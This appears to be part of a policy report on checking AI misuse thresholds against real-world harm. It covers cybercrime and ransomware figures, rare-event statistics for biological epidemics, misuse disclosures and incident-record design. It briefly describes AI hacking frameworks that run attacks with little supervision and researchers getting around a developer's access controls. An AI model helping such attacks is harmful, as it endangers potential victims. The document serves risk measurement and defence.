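Counts of attacks or flaws do not measure damage. The FBI received reports of $20.9 billion in cybercrime losses for 2025, and victims linked $893 million of that to AI, according to SecureWorld's article *FBI*. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that US insurers received 20% more cyber claims in 2025. But the number of policies grew by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. These figures describe the year before the thresholds were crossed, so they can serve only as a baseline.

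Attacks and losses can also move in opposite directions. The security company GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, gives figures for the victims that GuidePoint helped to negotiate:

| Third quarter | Cases | Clients who paid | Average payment | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
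| 2025 | 18 | 9 | $240,000 | $2.2 million |
| 2026 | 29 | about 6 | $321,000 | $1.9 million |

Cases rose by 61%, but the total paid in ransoms fell by about 11%. The sample is small, and the table excludes recovery costs, which make up most of the damage from ransomware. Even so, the rise in cases was a poor guide to the change in ransom payments.

One huge theft can also distort a yearly total. In October, hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than a quarter of all losses reported to the FBI for 2025. A validation study would need to report such events separately, or a single crime could make the cutoff seem right or wrong.

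### Why the rise in attacks does not validate a cutoff

The autumn attacks are good evidence that criminals can do damage with AI, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI or anyone else set a threshold at the right level.

One reason is that the attackers may not have used the models that had crossed a threshold. The NCSC blamed hacking frameworks, which are programs that let an AI model run an attack with little supervision, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorized access to commercial models. If open models had reached GPT-5.5's level by September, the timing would support a threshold at about that level. If the attackers' models were much weaker, they would count as misses, because attackers used them to do harm even though they scored below the cutoff. To find out which, someone would have to identify the models and run them on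 the same tests.

The frameworks themselves may explain much of the rise. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC did not see attackers exploit new kinds of weakness, and that it found the frameworks relied on tools a typical attacker could already get. The frameworks still helped attackers because they worked quickly, searched exhaustively, learned from failures and cost little to run. A test of the model alone, or with different software, could miss most of that benefit.

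Better detection could account for some of the increase too. The NCSC described the attacks as noisy and easy to detect, so defenders may notice a larger share of them than of attacks by careful human hackers. After a month of news about AI-powered breaches, investigators are also more likely to look for signs of AI.

Defenders also use AI, so its net effect is harder to see. Microsoft fixed 975 flaws in September, and attackers had exploited only three of them by then. Criminals might have found any of the others first. But attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, and Google's researchers think criminals may be using AI to turn fixes into attacks on people who have not yet installed the fixes (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

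Safeguards also make it harder to check a threshold against events. If a developer adds safeguards because a model crossed a threshold, and the safeguards work, the model does little harm. An outsider could then wrongly conclude that the model never needed them.

Finally, there is no comparison group, because nobody can observe October 2026 without its AI models. Researchers could partly make up for this by comparing types of attack. Suppose network break-ins rose from 200 to 340 a month after an open model passed a cutoff on a network test, while telephone scams, which the test does not cover, rose from 300 to 330. If break-ins would otherwise have grown by the same 10%, there would have been 220 a month, and the other 120 might be due to the model.

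Even a clear rise in harm after GPT-5.5's release would not locate the cutoff precisely. The cutoff could lie anywhere between the level of earlier models, which never completed the simulated network attack, and the level of GPT-5.5. To narrow that range, researchers would need to track harm after the release of several models that had different scores but were released under similar conditions.

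### Too rare to count

For biological weapons, there may never be enough events to check a threshold against. In the forecasts collected by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. If the risk stayed constant, there would be one such epidemic about every 333 years on average at the lower figure and every 67 years at the higher one.

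If the risk were 1.5% a year, the chance of n years without an epidemic would be 0.985ⁿ. This falls below 5% only after 199 years:

0.985¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.049

Researchers would therefore need 199 years without an epidemic to reject the higher figure with the usual 95% confidence. Even if the true risk were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no epidemic in that time would be only 55% (0.997¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.55). To keep the chance of a wrong answer to 5% in each direction, researchers would need to count epidemics for a little over 600 years.

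People who only want to update their beliefs can learn something sooner. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would still give the higher one a 47% chance of being right after ten years without an epidemic, but an 83% chance after a single epidemic in the first year. Anthropic added its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, and the absence of an epidemic since then is almost no evidence about whether it needed them.

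The assumption of constant risk is also unrealistic, because developers release better models every few months and safeguards change with them. A regulator has only one world to observe, so it cannot collect 600 years of data in one year, as a hospital can by following 600 patients.

### Evidence short of an epidemic

Researchers can check the observable parts of the prediction behind a threshold. Laboratory trials test whether novices who use higher-scoring models are more likely to complete a harmless equivalent of a dangerous step. Medical researchers make a similar substitution when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. The substitution works only if the substitute and the real outcome rise and fall together, and nobody has shown this for laboratory tasks and biological attacks.

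Developers can also score experts' forecasts, but only on questions whose answers become known. A developer could ask experts to predict next year's trial results and how many misuse attempts its monitoring will find, then give more weight to the experts who did well. Their forecasts of a rare catastrophe would still be untested. Opinion surveys provide even weaker evidence because they only measure how many experts share a view. In one survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. That view is also about AI in general rather than any test score.

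Reports of attempted misuse are closer to the event itself. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases, found between December and August, in which people might have used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of them, researchers sought help with gain-of-function work, which makes a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Anthropic acknowledged that intent was hard to determine. It took the cases as evidence that researchers associated with "state actors of concern" routinely get around its access controls, not as a sign of an imminent threat from its models.

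Because these cases involve trained researchers, they do not test whether Anthropic's lower biological cutoff is in the right place for novices. They suggest, however, that a threat model that excludes state programs leaves out people who are already trying to use the models.

The number five is also hard to interpret. It covers only the cases Anthropic noticed, and better monitoring could raise it without any change in misuse. Suppose the next nine months brought ten cases. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, ten or more of the 15 cases would fall in the second period by chance about 15% of the time. Anthropic could make the count useful by publishing how many accounts it checked, how it chose them and what the models contributed.

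Turner's review of the field focuses on the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Laboratory trials, scored forecasts and misuse reports each provide part of the missing evidence, but they would support a threshold much better if researchers collected them for the same models. For example, a trial could show that a model helps novices, and misuse reports could show whether novices are asking it for that kind of help.

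### What incident reports would have to record

Current records rarely make it possible to check a threshold against events. The insurer Allianz finds that most AI losses are recorded under other labels, such as cyber or product liability, and that most insurers cannot yet track them (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Allianz is building a system that sorts losses by cause. One of its four categories, "AI-accelerated" losses, covers deepfake fraud and automated attacks, the losses that matter most for misuse thresholds.

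A label alone would not make a threshold testable. For each serious incident, investigators would also need to record:

| What to record | Why it matters for a threshold |
|---|---|
| The AI model, its version and how the attackers got it | Connects the incident to a test score and to release conditions |
| The software used with the model | A good framework can make a weaker model dangerous |
| The steps where AI helped | Shows whether the test covers the right bottleneck |
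| Whether the attack would probably have worked without AI | Separates added harm from baseline risk |
| The loss, measured the same way each time | Allows estimates of expected harm |
| How investigators knew that AI was involved | Lets analysts correct for better detection |

Developers would have to add the attempts their safeguards blocked. Otherwise a dangerous model with good safeguards would look the same as a harmless one.

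Only about 2% of the complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI, but many victims of a well-written scam could not have known whether AI was used, so investigators should not rely on victims to notice it. If investigators examined a random sample of 1,000 complaints for signs of AI, they could estimate the share with detectable signs to within about three percentage points. Repeating this every few months with the same method would show whether that share was rising.

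Open models are the hardest to track because criminals can run them on their own computers, leaving no records with the developer. Researchers can still watch for the attacks. VulnCheck runs real but deliberately vulnerable machines, called canaries. In the first half of 2026, it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws against them. A fixed set of such machines would count attempts as well as successes, without relying on victims to come forward. Investigators would still have to identify the model used in each attack, which may be possible only when police seize an attacker's computer or a framework leaves recognizable traces.

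Someone also has to be responsible for collecting this information. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring, recording and reporting out of their review of open problems in AI risk management to keep its scope manageable. A regulator could start with hacking, where a useful record might take months to build. It could ask insurers and security firms to use the same reporting form, and ask independent evaluators to test the models named in the reports.
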